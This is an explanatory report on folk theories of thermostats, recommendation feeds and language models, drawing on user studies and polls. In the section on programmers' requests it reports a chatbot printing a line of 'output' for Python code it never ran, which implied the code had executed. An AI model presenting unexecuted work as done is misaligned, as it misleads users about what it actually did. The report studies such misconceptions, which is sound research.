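# Folk theories of how AI systems behave, and why they fail under new conditions

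## What a folk theory is and what counts as a new condition

A folk theory is an informal causal belief about how something works, which guides what a person expects from it and does with it. People have folk theories about moving objects, living things and household appliances. They also have folk theories about recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a person sees, and about language models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. These beliefs often work well in the situations where people formed them and fail when something changes. The pattern is easier to see in a simpler machine, the home thermostat.

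### Two theories of the thermostat

*Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) draws on interviews with 30 Michigan households about energy use, further interviews with 12 people about heating, and automatic hourly records of thermostat settings in 26 New Jersey townhouses. Kempton inferred that people held two theories of how a thermostat works. According to the feedback theory, the thermostat switches the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room reaches it. The furnace burns at a constant rate, so a higher setting only makes it run longer. According to the valve theory, the dial controls how fast heat flows, as a tap controls water. One informant, called Bill in the paper, compared the dial to a car's gas pedal. The valve theory is false for an ordinary furnace of the time. Turning the dial to 85°F brings a cold house to 68°F no sooner than turning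 it to 68°F.

Kempton roughly estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. Two of his 12 informants gave the theory in full and at least three more in part. In a Welsh study of 38 new houses, 62% of the residents interviewed thought that turning the dial up full would warm a cold house faster. Among 43 college students in Massachusetts, the share ranged from 24% to 46%, depending on what the researchers had asked them beforehand. Records of actual settings don't reliably show which theory people hold. In one townhouse somebody adjusted the dial almost every waking hour, as a believer in the valve theory might, but Kempton had no interviews from that house and conceded that a family quarrel over the temperature could produce the same pattern. A later trial with smart radiator valves, *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial*,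 recorded settings in 47 flats for a year and found that about a quarter of the households hardly touched the controls, which could mean that they believed in feedback or that they didn't care.

Kempton was most interested in how well the false theory worked. A valve theorist expects the house to cool when the weather turns cold, and so turns the dial up. This is right in many houses, because drafts and uneven heating chill the outer rooms. Someone who comes in from the cold still feels cold after the air has reached the usual temperature, because clothes, walls and furniture warm more slowly, so a higher setting helps for a while. The valve theory also correctly predicts that a lower setting overnight saves fuel, but for the wrong reason. The saving comes from a cooler house losing less heat through its walls. One informant's husband, who correctly held the feedback theory of the thermostat,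 wrongly concluded that reheating the house in the morning would cancel the saving, because he had no theory of heat loss.

The valve theory wastes fuel when somebody turns the dial far up to heat the house quickly and then forgets to turn it down. It also encourages constant adjustment, which takes effort. Gentner (2002), in *Mental Models, Psychology of*, calls such adjustment extremely wasteful of fuel. Kempton was less critical, and thought that converting everyone to the feedback theory might increase fuel use if people then stopped lowering the heat at night. Neither compares fuel use between households that hold the different theories, so the dispute stays open. Kempton also slightly overstates the case for the valve theory, because people who hold the feedback theory can still turn the dial up for half an hour when they are cold.

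A new condition can also be a change in the device. The blog post *thermostats mental models and physics* (2013) describes a home furnace with a modulating gas valve, which varies the flow of gas to the burner, so the rate of heating is no longer constant. The feedback theory held by Kempton's informants assumes a constant rate. That premise is false for this furnace, even though the theory hasn't changed.

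### Folk theories and mental models

Researchers disagree about what counts as a folk theory. *The Algorithm and the User* (DeVito, Hancock and colleagues, 2018) compares four definitions and finds that all four treat it as informal knowledge but differ on how causal and how intuitive it has to be. Susan Gelman and Cristine Legare describe folk theories as intuitive and causal, and hold that people build them to make sense of what happens around them and to act on it. *What's the Folk Theory?* (French and Hancock, 2017), a study of beliefs about the Facebook and Twitter feeds, ties the notion to a single system. It describes a folk theory as an "intuitive, causal explanation about a system" that shapes how someone thinks about that system and uses it, as quoted in *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (Alvarado, Heuer and colleagues, 2020). The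 causal element is worth keeping because someone who believes that one thing causes another, rather than having only noticed that the two go together, has a view about what would happen if one of them changed, and that view may be wrong.

Another of the four definitions restricts folk theories to non-professionals. Lin (2026) rejects this restriction in *Six misconceptions about large language models* and argues that "folk" describes the kind of explanation, regardless of the training of the person who gives it, and that a researcher can hold an informal account and a technical one at the same time. Studies outside computing support this. According to *The effect of abstract versus concrete framing on judgments*, expert biologists under time pressure fall back on an intuitive biology in which plants are not alive. A further reason to include experts in the case of AI is that, as Alvarado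 and colleagues note, even the people who train these systems cannot fully explain them.

A mental model is the representation a person uses to work out what a system will do with a given input. The term comes from two main lines of research. Johnson-Laird (2010), in *Mental models and human reasoning*, argues that people reason by building models of the possibilities a description allows and drawing conclusions from them. Suppose three objects, A, B and C, stand in a row from left to right, with D in front of A and E in front of C. People can picture the layout and see that D is to the left of E, without applying any rule of logic. Gentner separates these temporary models from the lasting knowledge people have of a device or a domain. Norman (1983), in a chapter of *Mental Models*, discusses the lasting kind, which is the kind that matters for AI systems. Norman distinguishes the system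 itself, the accurate account that its designers or teachers give of it, and the user's own model, which is usually incomplete and unstable and only has to be good enough to use. Norman watched people use pocket calculators and saw them press the clear button several times before each problem. One of the calculators did need two presses and others needed none, but by following one rule for all of them, people didn't have to remember which was which.

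Folk theories and mental models overlap, but Gentner treats mental models as typically more specific. Someone who believes the thermostat dial is a valve has a folk theory, and is running a mental model when they use that belief to work out what 85°F will do to a cold bedroom tonight. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) adds that folk theories cover things a mental model leaves out, such as what the company behind a feed wants.

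A folk theory is different from trust, attitude and technical knowledge. Bill believed that a high thermostat setting would heat the house faster, yet he sometimes avoided one because it struck him as sinful. His attitude overruled his theory, and an observer who saw only the dial would have taken him for a feedback theorist. He also said he didn't know how thermostats work, within minutes of giving a complete account of them with rules for their use, so he had a theory despite lacking technical knowledge. Trust is a willingness to rely on something. Popowski and colleagues start from the finding that people trust algorithms more when they can predict them, but a person may decline to rely on a system precisely because they can predict it very well.

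### Soundness and predictive accuracy

The soundness of a folk theory is how far it matches what actually drives the system's behavior. Its predictive accuracy is the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the system, under stated conditions. If T(x) is the answer a person's theory gives for case x, and S(x) is what the system does, then

predictive accuracy = (number of cases where T(x) = S(x)) ÷ (number of cases considered).

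Disagreement cases are those where a folk theory's prediction differs from what the system does. The theory's accuracy depends on how common they are in the set of cases being counted. Suppose a person makes 100 requests in a month and 5 of them are disagreement cases. The theory is 95% accurate for that month. If the person changes jobs and requests of that kind become half of the work, accuracy falls to 50%, even though neither the theory nor the system has changed.

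A theory can be highly accurate without being sound. Kenneth Craik, the psychologist who introduced the idea of mental models in the 1940s, gave the example of Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of cranks and geared shafts. *Reasoning about possibilities* recounts that the machine had the same relation of input to output as the tides, but its structure did not resemble the earth, the moon or the sea. A sound theory can also give wrong predictions, as it did for the husband who understood the thermostat correctly but had no theory of heat loss.

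Researchers measure prediction and soundness in different ways. Popowski and colleagues tested prediction directly. They showed each of 1,250 people a feed ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without explaining how it worked, and had them guess which of two new posts the algorithm would place higher. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, set out to measure soundness. They gave 62 people a music recommender for five days and taught about half of them how it determined which artists were similar. Participants answered six multiple-choice questions about which action would best achieve a stated goal, such as hearing more music like the Beatles. Each answer counted +1 or −1, multiplied by a confidence rating from 1 to 4, so scores ran from −24 to +24. The group that had learned how the recommender worked scored higher both at the start and after five days, and the participants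 whose scores improved most were more likely to get it to play what they wanted. But choosing which action will work is itself a prediction, so such scores measure soundness only indirectly, and somebody with a good rule of thumb could do well on them.

### How a feed and a language model work

A social media or video feed starts with far more items than anyone could look at. The system narrows them to a set of candidates, scores each one and shows the highest-scoring items first. Popowski and colleagues report that on most large platforms the score combines signals of engagement, such as likes, shares, comments, views and time spent on an item, usually with a preference for newer posts. Typically, a machine-learning model estimates how likely the user is to click, watch or comment, and the company decides how much each action counts. The ranking therefore depends on the user's past behavior,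 what other people did with the same item and weights the company can change at any time, but the user sees only the sorted list. In 2016, YouTube's engineers described a system like this, in which one neural network used a person's viewing history, searches and demographics to pick candidates and a second ranked them. Alvarado and colleagues could not establish whether YouTube still used it four years later.

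A language model uses a large set of numbers, called weights, to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Lin describes two stages of training. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights over a vast body of text until the model predicts the next token well. In fine-tuning, they adjust the weights again, using examples of good responses and people's judgments about which of two responses is better. Fine-tuning is why a chatbot answers a question, where a pretrained model might just continue the text. The weights then stay fixed while people use the model. The only other information the model has in a given exchange is its context: the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents supplied. A user who corrects a chatbot changes the context, not the weights. Software usually picks each token partly at random from the likelier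 ones, so the same question can get different answers.

People use a product built around the model. The company writes hidden instructions, adds filters, and may connect the model to tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. The product can also store notes about a user and add them to the context of a later conversation. Some products run in a loop, where software carries out an action the model has written, such as a database query, and adds the result to the context. Two products built on the same model can therefore behave quite differently. Lin traces several common misconceptions to treating the model and the product as one thing.

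### Users, overseers and new conditions

A user is a person who relies on a system's output for their own purposes. An overseer is a person or body that decides whether to approve, restrict, check or stop a system. A doctor who reads a model's suggested diagnosis is a user, and the hospital committee that allowed the model onto the ward is an overseer. The doctor is also an overseer when deciding whether to check the suggestion. It is harder for the committee to form an adequate theory, because its approval covers patients nobody has seen yet, while a user needs to predict only the next few answers.

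A new condition is a change that alters which cases a person's theory must predict. It can come from five directions:

- Task: someone who has used a chatbot to draft letters asks it to check a contract.
- Inputs: a clerk who has been giving a model typed invoices starts giving it photographs of handwritten ones.
- Model version: a company replaces the model behind its assistant overnight, and a familiar request gets a different kind of answer.
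- Setting: a model that only answered questions gains access to a user's email and can send messages.
- Training: a developer fine-tunes a model to refuse medical questions, and it begins to refuse harmless ones about diet.

The list is a working device for this report, not an established classification, and its entries overlap. For example, a new version nearly always involves new training. The list separates the two because training can change while the starting model stays the same. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, refused many political questions or gave the party line. Lin describes how independent groups fine-tuned it on factual answers to those questions, producing variants that refused less and kept their ability to reason. A theory about "what DeepSeek-R1 will say" therefore has to be about a particular variant.

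A change of setting is easy to overlook because the model stays the same. In a 2024 trial that Lin reports, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could have been chance, although GPT-4 alone beat the conventional group by 16 points. A follow-up trial used the same cases but had the doctor and the model assess each one separately before the model combined the two assessments. Accuracy was 82–85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The comparison between the two trials is loose because they were run separately, but anyone who had concluded from the first that GPT-4 does little for doctors had a theory that covered only one way of working with it.

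## What people believe about recommendation feeds

The simplest theory of a social media feed is that it shows everything. Many Facebook users still held it in 2015, nine years after the company launched its News Feed. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users around Champaign, Illinois, chosen to roughly match the US population in gender, age, ethnicity and income. They asked each person whether a public post shared by an imaginary friend, Sarah, would appear in their feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook left anything out. When they missed a friend's post, they blamed themselves for scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely.

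The researchers then opened FeedVis, an application they had built for the study. It fetched up to a week of posts by all of a participant's friends and set them beside the posts Facebook had put in the feed. Eleven of the unaware participants learned that they had been wrong about particular people. Seven had assumed that certain friends never posted, and a few thought a friend had left Facebook. Others had concluded that a friend was hiding posts from them because the two weren't close. These conclusions followed from the false belief that the feed showed everything. If it had, a friend who never appeared in it would have been either silent or hiding posts.

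Long use of Facebook did not teach people that it filters their feeds. Participants who were aware of the filtering did not differ noticeably from those who were unaware in years of membership or number of friends. But the aware group opened Facebook 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 times for the unaware group. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filtering, because Facebook shows managers how many people each post reaches. Eslami and colleagues conclude that people need active engagement to discover the algorithm without outside help. However, the study had 40 participants and no experiment, and awareness could also lead to engagement, since someone who already suspects filtering has more reason to look for the settings.

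### Missing posts and invisible algorithms

In a survey also published in 2015, Emilee Rader and Rebecca Gray asked Facebook users whether their feed showed them every post their friends made, and analyzed the explanations people wrote. The result looks quite different from the Illinois one. According to *Facebook : how do people perceive NewsFeed curation algorithm*, a post on the marketing blog IntoTheMinds, 73% felt that some stories were hidden, but only 20% speculated that an algorithm might be responsible.

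Alvarado and colleagues list the six kinds of belief that Rader and Gray found. Some people thought there was no selection. Some thought that friends restricted who could see a post, which is again a theory about friends rather than Facebook. Some believed that the feed would not show what they preferred unless they intervened, and others blamed the feed for posts they had missed. Some noticed regularities that did not fit their expectations, and the last group speculated about an algorithm. These beliefs suggest different responses. A person who blames a friend's privacy settings might complain to the friend, while one who blames the ranking might visit the friend's page more often.

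Two years later, some students still thought Facebook simply put the newest stories at the top, according to MediaShift's *New Research Shows Students Are Largely Unaware of News Personalization* (2017). They could describe liking, sharing and commenting in detail but said little about how these actions affected what they saw.

### Ten theories of one feed

People who know about the ranking disagree about how it works. *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, a 2016 paper from the group behind the Illinois study, identifies ten folk theories from interviews with 40 Facebook users before, during and after they saw alternative displays of their feeds. Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories”* reports these theories with quotes from the participants.

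| Theory | What a believer thinks |
|---|---|
| Personal engagement | The more you interact with a friend, the more of that friend's posts you see |
| Global popularity | Posts with more likes and comments reach more people |
| Format | The type of post matters; one participant thought plain text reached more people than photos or video |
| Narcissus | You see more from people who resemble you, such as members of the same rugby club |
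| Original content | Your own photo travels further than one you share from another page |
| Control panel | Your settings and the posts you have hidden determine what appears |
| Loud and quiet friends | Friends who post constantly can crowd out everyone else |
| Eye of Providence | Facebook is all-seeing and can work out things such as your politics |
| Fresh blood | New friends get more prominence |
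| Randomness | Facebook shows an arbitrary share of each friend's posts |

Several of these theories can be true together, and a real ranking could easily combine popularity with personal engagement. They differ more in what a person can do with them. Someone who believes the feed is random, for example, can explain any missing post but has no way to get it back. When asked how they would change their feeds, participants drew on only two of the theories, personal engagement and the control panel. Eight of the 40 couldn't think of any way to do it.

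Much larger surveys exist, but their data are less specific. French and Hancock collected metaphors for the Facebook and Twitter feeds from 3,375 people, then used two further samples of about 1,500 each to group the metaphors into underlying theories. A metaphor can show a person's attitude to a feed without showing which of two posts they expect to see first.

In 2019, Alvarado and colleagues interviewed 18 YouTube viewers from Belgium, Costa Rica and Germany. The participants were 37 to 60 years old and had university degrees but no training in computing. YouTube labels its recommendations as such, and these viewers generally knew that a system chose the videos. They drew maps of whatever they thought influenced their recommendations, and the researchers then suggested factors they had not mentioned.

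Participants' beliefs about YouTube's recommendations fell into four groups. The first was about the viewer's own actions, such as searches and past viewing, and the second was about the behavior of other users. The third was about how the algorithm works, including how it judges two people or two videos to be similar. The fourth was about the company. Some participants believed that advertisers paid for recommendations, that firms exchanged data about them, or that YouTube hired psychologists to keep people watching. Knowing that an algorithm exists did not give participants a precise theory of it. One thought that subscribing to a channel brought more videos on the same topic, and another thought it brought more from that channel only. Nobody mentioned subscriptions until the interviewers did, so some of these beliefs may have formed during the interview.

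### A theory of a feed that did not exist yet

In February 2016 BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would start ranking tweets by relevance instead of time. Users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. For *Algorithms ruin everything*, DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz collected 102,827 English-language tweets from the following days. They classified 10,050 by hand and used these to train software that classified the rest.

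The paper calls the report false because Twitter did not make the change described. But that same week, Twitter introduced an optional setting that put selected tweets first, so users were right to expect ranking, although it did not replace their existing timeline.

In the hand-classified set, 68% of tweets were negative and fewer than 1% were positive. Only 2,321 (23%) expressed any theory of what an algorithm would do. Most of these were vague, saying that it would somehow spoil Twitter or that the timeline would no longer be a timeline. Another 113 predicted that Twitter would become like Facebook, applying a theory of one system to another. About 7% of the whole set, 717 tweets, said what the ranking would favor: popular posts, whatever suited Twitter, or posts the user was likely to want. The researchers counted opinions about consequences as folk theories, but many of the vague ones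 would not qualify if a folk theory had to be causal.

People with more specific theories about Twitter's new ranking tended to make more specific complaints. Those who saw the ranking as a way to make money, for example, mostly expected Twitter to promote what it wanted people to see. None of the users had experienced the new ranking, so they based these theories on other platforms, the news and what other users said.

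### Where theories come from and how they spread

In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018) asked 28 people aged 19 to 25 how Facebook, Twitter or Instagram decided who saw their posts. Participants built a model of the feed by arranging cards that each named one possible factor. The researchers then offered more cards and watched what people did with them.

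Most participants (89%) used evidence from the platform itself. An exchange student from Singapore rejected the idea that Instagram ranked posts by location, because posts from people in the United States did not appear ahead of those from friends at home. That is a reasonable test, although a strong preference for close friends could have hidden a weak effect of location. Another student noticed that Instagram's search results depended on hashtags, began adding them to photographs, and got more attention from the intended audience. The student concluded that hashtags were the main factor in how widely posts were distributed. The increase in attention fits that theory, but it would also fit if hashtags had only a small effect.

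Half of the participants combined what they saw with outside sources such as friends and magazines. One had suspected for years that likes and comments affected the Facebook feed, and felt sure once a boyfriend agreed. The boyfriend had got the idea from a post on the discussion site Reddit, so both may have picked up the same rumor instead of reaching the same conclusion independently.

The researchers judged 61% of the theories to be malleable and 29% rigid, and could not classify the rest. People with rigid theories relied mostly on their own observations and tended to ignore the additional cards or place them low. One participant with a malleable theory tripled the number of factors in the model. These figures may overstate how readily people revise their beliefs in daily life, because adding a card that an interviewer has just handed over is easier than abandoning a posting habit that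 seems to work.

People whose income depends on being seen have more reason to compare notes. Instagram shares few details of how its ranking works (Cotter, 2019, *Playing the visibility game*). Creators fill the gap by exchanging experiences, which researchers call algorithmic gossip (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*). Much of this talk is public. In *Attached to "The Algorithm"*, Register, Qin and colleagues analyzed 1,100 posts and comments from a Reddit forum about Instagram, where users tried to make sense of changes in their visibility.

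Many people believe in shadowbanning, in which a platform secretly reduces the reach of someone's posts. The belief has some basis. *Do Not Recommend* (Gillespie, 2022) describes how many platforms leave up content that comes close to breaking their rules but keep it out of recommendations, feeds or search results. YouTube and Facebook have acknowledged the practice most clearly. But this doesn't show that a platform has suppressed any particular creator. A post may also reach few people because early viewers ignored it or because competing posts did better, and the creator sees the same low number in each case. Other creators can share similar stories, but they usually lack the evidence to tell which explanation is right.

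Fan communities go further and organize around a theory. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, spent two years observing 43 leaders of 12 fan clubs in China, each club with more than 100,000 followers, and interviewed them and 15 ordinary fans. The leaders worked out how a platform's ranking seemed to respond, turned this into instructions and persuaded others to follow them. Ordinary fans carried out the tasks but had no say in the strategy. A theory can therefore guide many people who have never examined it, even when the few leaders behind it are mistaken.

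*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 of whom had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw. Participants came from an online survey service, so the figure is only a rough estimate of how common the behavior is.

### Which beliefs have researchers checked?

Most interview studies record what people believe without testing whether it is true. DeVito and colleagues told the participants in their card exercise that the researchers had no accurate model for comparison. Alvarado and colleagues could not measure accuracy because YouTube does not publish enough about its system, so they could only compare the interviews with the company's public statements. YouTube has said there that it considers how long people watch a video, which none of the participants mentioned when talking about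 their viewing history. FeedVis was an exception because it used the posts themselves to test the belief that the feed showed everything. Popowski and colleagues avoided the problem by controlling the rankings in their experiment, which used 25 ranking algorithms.

Beliefs about feedback buttons are easier to check, because a researcher can press a button and see what happens. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Mozilla recruited 22,722 YouTube users to install a browser extension that added a button for rejecting recommended videos. The extension passed each rejection to YouTube through one of the platform's own feedback options, except in a control group, where it sent nothing. Mozilla then compared how often YouTube went on to recommend similar videos. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of the unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, the dislike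 button 12%, and "Not interested" 11%. The belief that "Not interested" does nothing is therefore closer to the truth than the belief that it clears a subject from the feed.

That holds for Mozilla's volunteers, at least. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) used automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to get rid of it, each by a single method. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the home page on average, but it had little effect on the videos suggested beside the one playing. These accounts had short, artificial histories and pressed the button repeatedly, whereas Mozilla's volunteers had years of viewing history and kept using YouTube as they pleased. A belief about the button can therefore be accurate for one kind of account or one part of the site but not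 another.

Recent studies of feed controls give more evidence about how people use them than about how platforms respond. Li and colleagues interviewed 34 users of platforms such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Xiaohongshu, an app for sharing posts and videos. Besides pressing "Not interested", people skipped videos quickly or clicked on posts to send the system a signal. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, note that users find it hard to see what in-feed controls do. The researchers' browser extension for YouTube Shorts imitates such signals for the user. In a 10-day trial with 15 people, its users wanted to see 49% of the videos in their feeds, compared with 20% for people who had to start the process themselves. But the extension also inserted and removed videos directly, so the difference does not measure how much YouTube responded to the signals.

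Published ranking code offers another kind of check. In 2023 Twitter released much of the code behind its recommended feed, along with the weights it gave to different actions. The system multiplied the estimated probability of each action by its weight and added up the results:

score = (weight of action 1 × its probability) + (weight of action 2 × its probability) + …

In 2023, Twitter scored tweets by multiplying the chance that a user would take each action by that action's weight, then adding the results. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5, a reply that the tweet's author then engaged with 75, and a report −369. If a user had a 10% chance of liking a tweet and a 1% chance of replying, the like added 0.05 to the score and the reply 0.135, so the reply counted for more despite being much less likely. Users who believed that engagement drove ranking were right, but those who thought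 likes mattered most would often have predicted the wrong order.

The release did not include the trained models or the data behind them, so outsiders could not use it to work out what a given person would see. In January 2026 the company, by then called X, published the code of a new system that had dropped nearly all hand-written ranking rules and relied on a model trained on users' past engagement. Advice based on the 2023 weights is therefore out of date.

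Researchers can also ask whether a theory could work in principle. Some users believe they can get neglected content recommended to others by interacting with it as a group. Fedorova and colleagues analyzed a mathematical model of a recommender that infers each person's tastes from those of similar people. With limited data, it learns what the majority likes and recommends this to a minority with quite different tastes. If enough majority users raise their ratings of a minority item, the system begins to detect the minority's preferences and recommends better items to them. The increase has to be large enough for the system to detect, but not so large that it classifies the participants as members of the minority. A simulation with reading data from Goodreads gave a similar result. These findings make the users' theory plausible for one type of recommender, but the study did not test it on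 a live platform.

### How a platform change defeated the muted play

Korean pop fans believed that more plays moved a song up the chart on Melon, South Korea's leading music streaming service, and that a play counted even with the sound off. By that logic, they could raise an idol's ranking by leaving songs running on mute. Xiao and colleagues cite an estimate that this manipulation generated $33.2 million in revenue in 2022.

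In 2023 Melon changed its ranking to exclude muted plays. If a fan club produces 10,000 plays, 9,000 of them muted, and all meet the chart's other rules, the theory predicts that all 10,000 will count. That prediction was correct before the change, but afterwards only 1,000 count, and the 9,000 muted plays have become disagreement cases. The first half of the theory, that more plays help, is still true of the other 1,000, so fans who always listened with the sound on would have no reason to notice the change.

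Even fans who played songs on mute might take a while to notice that muted plays no longer counted if they looked only at the chart, because a song's position also depends on how other songs do. If rival fan clubs had relied on muted plays to the same extent, they would all lose counted plays together. The order might then hardly change, and a club whose song kept its place could still believe that muted plays were helping.

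In December 2020, Weibo, one of China's largest social media platforms, gave entertainment a separate trending section after fan communities had repeatedly pushed celebrities up its list of trending topics. The fans had helped cause this change by acting on a theory that worked. They might still have been right about how to make a topic trend, but doing so no longer put their idol in front of people who had come to the main list for the news.

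## What people believe about language models

Chatbots, unlike social media feeds, can answer questions about how they work, but their users don't seem to have better theories than feed users do. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post, analyzes published data from a poll of 2,301 American adults that the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research conducted in August 2025. Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots write text and answer questions. When asked what a chatbot does in response to a question, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database. Only 28% chose the most accurate option, that it guesses the next words from learned patterns. Another 21% thought it follows a script, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer. Frequent use of a chatbot, like long use of Facebook, apparently doesn't teach people how it works, since 44% of regular users chose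 the database and 27% chose next-word guessing.

### Looking up the answer

The database theory is partly true. Many chatbots can search the web or a set of documents, so someone who has seen this might reasonably choose "database" in a poll. Models can also reproduce famous passages and standard wording from their training data. But the weights don't contain a file of answers. Lin describes them as a lossy compression of the training data, and most of what a model writes recombines patterns from many sources.

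The mistaken belief that chatbots retrieve information matters most when the information does not exist. A search of a legal database for a nonexistent case returns no result, but a language model can produce a plausible name, court and date. In the US lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers submitted AI-generated citations to cases that did not exist. A lawyer who thinks a chatbot retrieves cases might check whether a case supports the argument without checking that it exists.

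The blog post suggests that the database theory leads people to trust chatbots too much. That is plausible, but the poll results in the post don't test it. On a question about what "hallucination" means, 51% of respondents knew that it refers to AI making things up. Users scored slightly lower than nonusers (49% against 52%), a gap too small to mean much. The question also partly tested vocabulary, since people can learn from experience that chatbots invent things without knowing the word for it.

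*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) used focus groups to study how laypeople form theories about chatbots. The theories concerned where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, what the chatbot is like and what users can expect of it, and they shaped how participants used chatbots. Participants formed them by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own conversations, and comparing chatbots to familiar objects. These methods could mislead people. For example, someone might compare a chatbot to a search engine because both take a typed question and return an answer, or think "machine learning" means that the machine keeps learning from whoever is using it.

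### What programmers asked a chatbot to do

O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, looked for mistaken expectations in real conversations. They used WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with a free chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. It could not open web pages, run code, accept files, produce images or recall earlier conversations, so the researchers could recognize requests for things it was unable to do.

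They picked 500 conversations involving the programming language Python at random and set aside 92 that turned out not to be in English or not about Python. In 50 of the rest they found a possible misconception. Some conversations contained more than one kind:

- In 20, the user expected the chatbot to read a web page or know how it was built. One user supplied a link to a dataset and asked for a program to detect fractures in the images. The chatbot returned a program without any information about how the data were arranged.
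- In 14, the user asked for checks that would require running the program, such as removing every error.
- In 7, the user wanted a calculation.
- In 4, the user asked the chatbot to run code, and in another 4 the user referred to an earlier conversation.

Some replies could have encouraged these expectations. When one user asked for the exponential of 75%, the chatbot wrote Python code for the calculation, followed by a line of "output" beginning 2.117. The chatbot had not run the code, but the number is right (e^0.75 ≈ 2.117), so the user had no reason to doubt that the code had run.

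The counts don't show how common misconceptions are, because the researchers had to infer beliefs from requests. Someone who asks a chatbot to remove all errors may know that it can't run the program and simply hope for better code. Three colleagues who had not chosen the 50 conversations labeled a sample of 29. Their agreement with the original labels was between 0.43 and 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.8. The method is also more likely to detect beliefs about a product's features. O'Brien and colleagues found no strong evidence of misconceptions about the model itself, but people rarely reveal those in a request.

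A mistaken expectation about a language model can become correct when the product changes. In 2023 OpenAI gave GPT-4 a tool for running Python, first as an option for paying subscribers and later by default. A user who had always expected ChatGPT to run code could therefore become right without learning anything.

### Learning from corrections and remembering conversations

When a user corrects a chatbot, it often apologizes and gives a better answer. The user may conclude that the chatbot has learned from the correction. This theory often holds within the same conversation, where later answers can also improve because the correction stays in the context. It fails in a new conversation unless the product has stored the correction.

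Students seem to value exchanges in which ChatGPT apologizes. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates. Apologies from ChatGPT predicted increased use more strongly than any kind of completed task did. This finding doesn't show whether students thought ChatGPT had learned anything.

Lin distinguishes three kinds of memory: the model's weights, its context, and whatever the product stores outside the model, such as logs, user profiles and files. People who think a chatbot remembers everything overlook that the weights are fixed and the context is limited in size, while people who think it remembers nothing overlook the product's own storage.

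The beliefs that a chatbot remembers earlier conversations and that it keeps working between messages can both mislead users. One WildChat user asked the chatbot to redo "the previous programming problem", of which it had no record. Another user, described by a member of O'Brien's team, received a reply that a task would take several weeks and came back weeks later to ask about progress. Some newer products can work in the background, but an ordinary chatbot does nothing between messages.

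The belief that a chatbot remembers nothing is riskier for privacy. WildChat's chatbot, for example, could not recall a conversation once it had ended, but the researchers who ran it kept the transcripts and published them with the users' consent. A user who tested its memory by asking about yesterday's conversation could easily have concluded, wrongly, that no record existed.

### "Just autocomplete"

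Journalists, critics and researchers often call language models "glorified autocomplete" or "stochastic parrots". They are right that pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token. Lin points out that some of these slogans began as narrower arguments. "Stochastic parrots" was shorthand for a critique of models' size, their data sources and the harms of synthetic text. It became a folk theory when people started using it as a general account of what language models can do.

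The mistake is to infer what a product can do from its model's training, because tools can make a large difference. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, which connected OpenAI's Codex model to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, compared with 0.00 to 0.44 for models without such tools. A geneticist who had tried one of those models and dismissed all language models as autocomplete would have been wrong about GeneGPT.

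### Lin's four distinctions and six misconceptions

Lin traces six misconceptions to a failure to make one or more of four distinctions:

- **Training and product.** How developers trained a model does not determine everything that a product built on it will do.
- **Distribution and sample.** A model assigns probabilities to many possible continuations, and any one answer is only a sample from them.
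- **Three kinds of memory.** The weights, the context and external storage hold different information for different lengths of time.
- **Competence and agency.** A system can perform a task well without having beliefs, desires or intentions.

| Misconception | What is true | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete | Pretraining teaches next-token prediction | Fine-tuning and tools change what the product can do |
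| Models give the average of the internet | Pretraining captures common patterns | Bland answers often come from product settings and standard instructions |
| Models just memorize their training data | They sometimes reproduce it word for word | Most output recombines patterns |
| Models remember everything about a user, or nothing | The weights are fixed and the context is limited | Products may store information separately |
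| Fine-tuning is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do have separate filters | Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold knowledge and skills |
| Models think like humans, or understand nothing | They perform many tasks competently | Competence does not establish a human-like mind, and the lack of one does not rule out competence |

The belief about fine-tuning matters to anyone who wants to remove a model's restrictions. In DeepSeek's official app, filters on the company's servers interrupted or overwrote replies on sensitive political subjects. Someone who downloaded the model to avoid the filters would still have gotten refusals, because fine-tuning had also trained the model itself to refuse.

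Lin's taxonomy is one author's conceptual analysis. It draws on other people's studies of users but doesn't measure how common each misconception is.

### Publishers' AI policies

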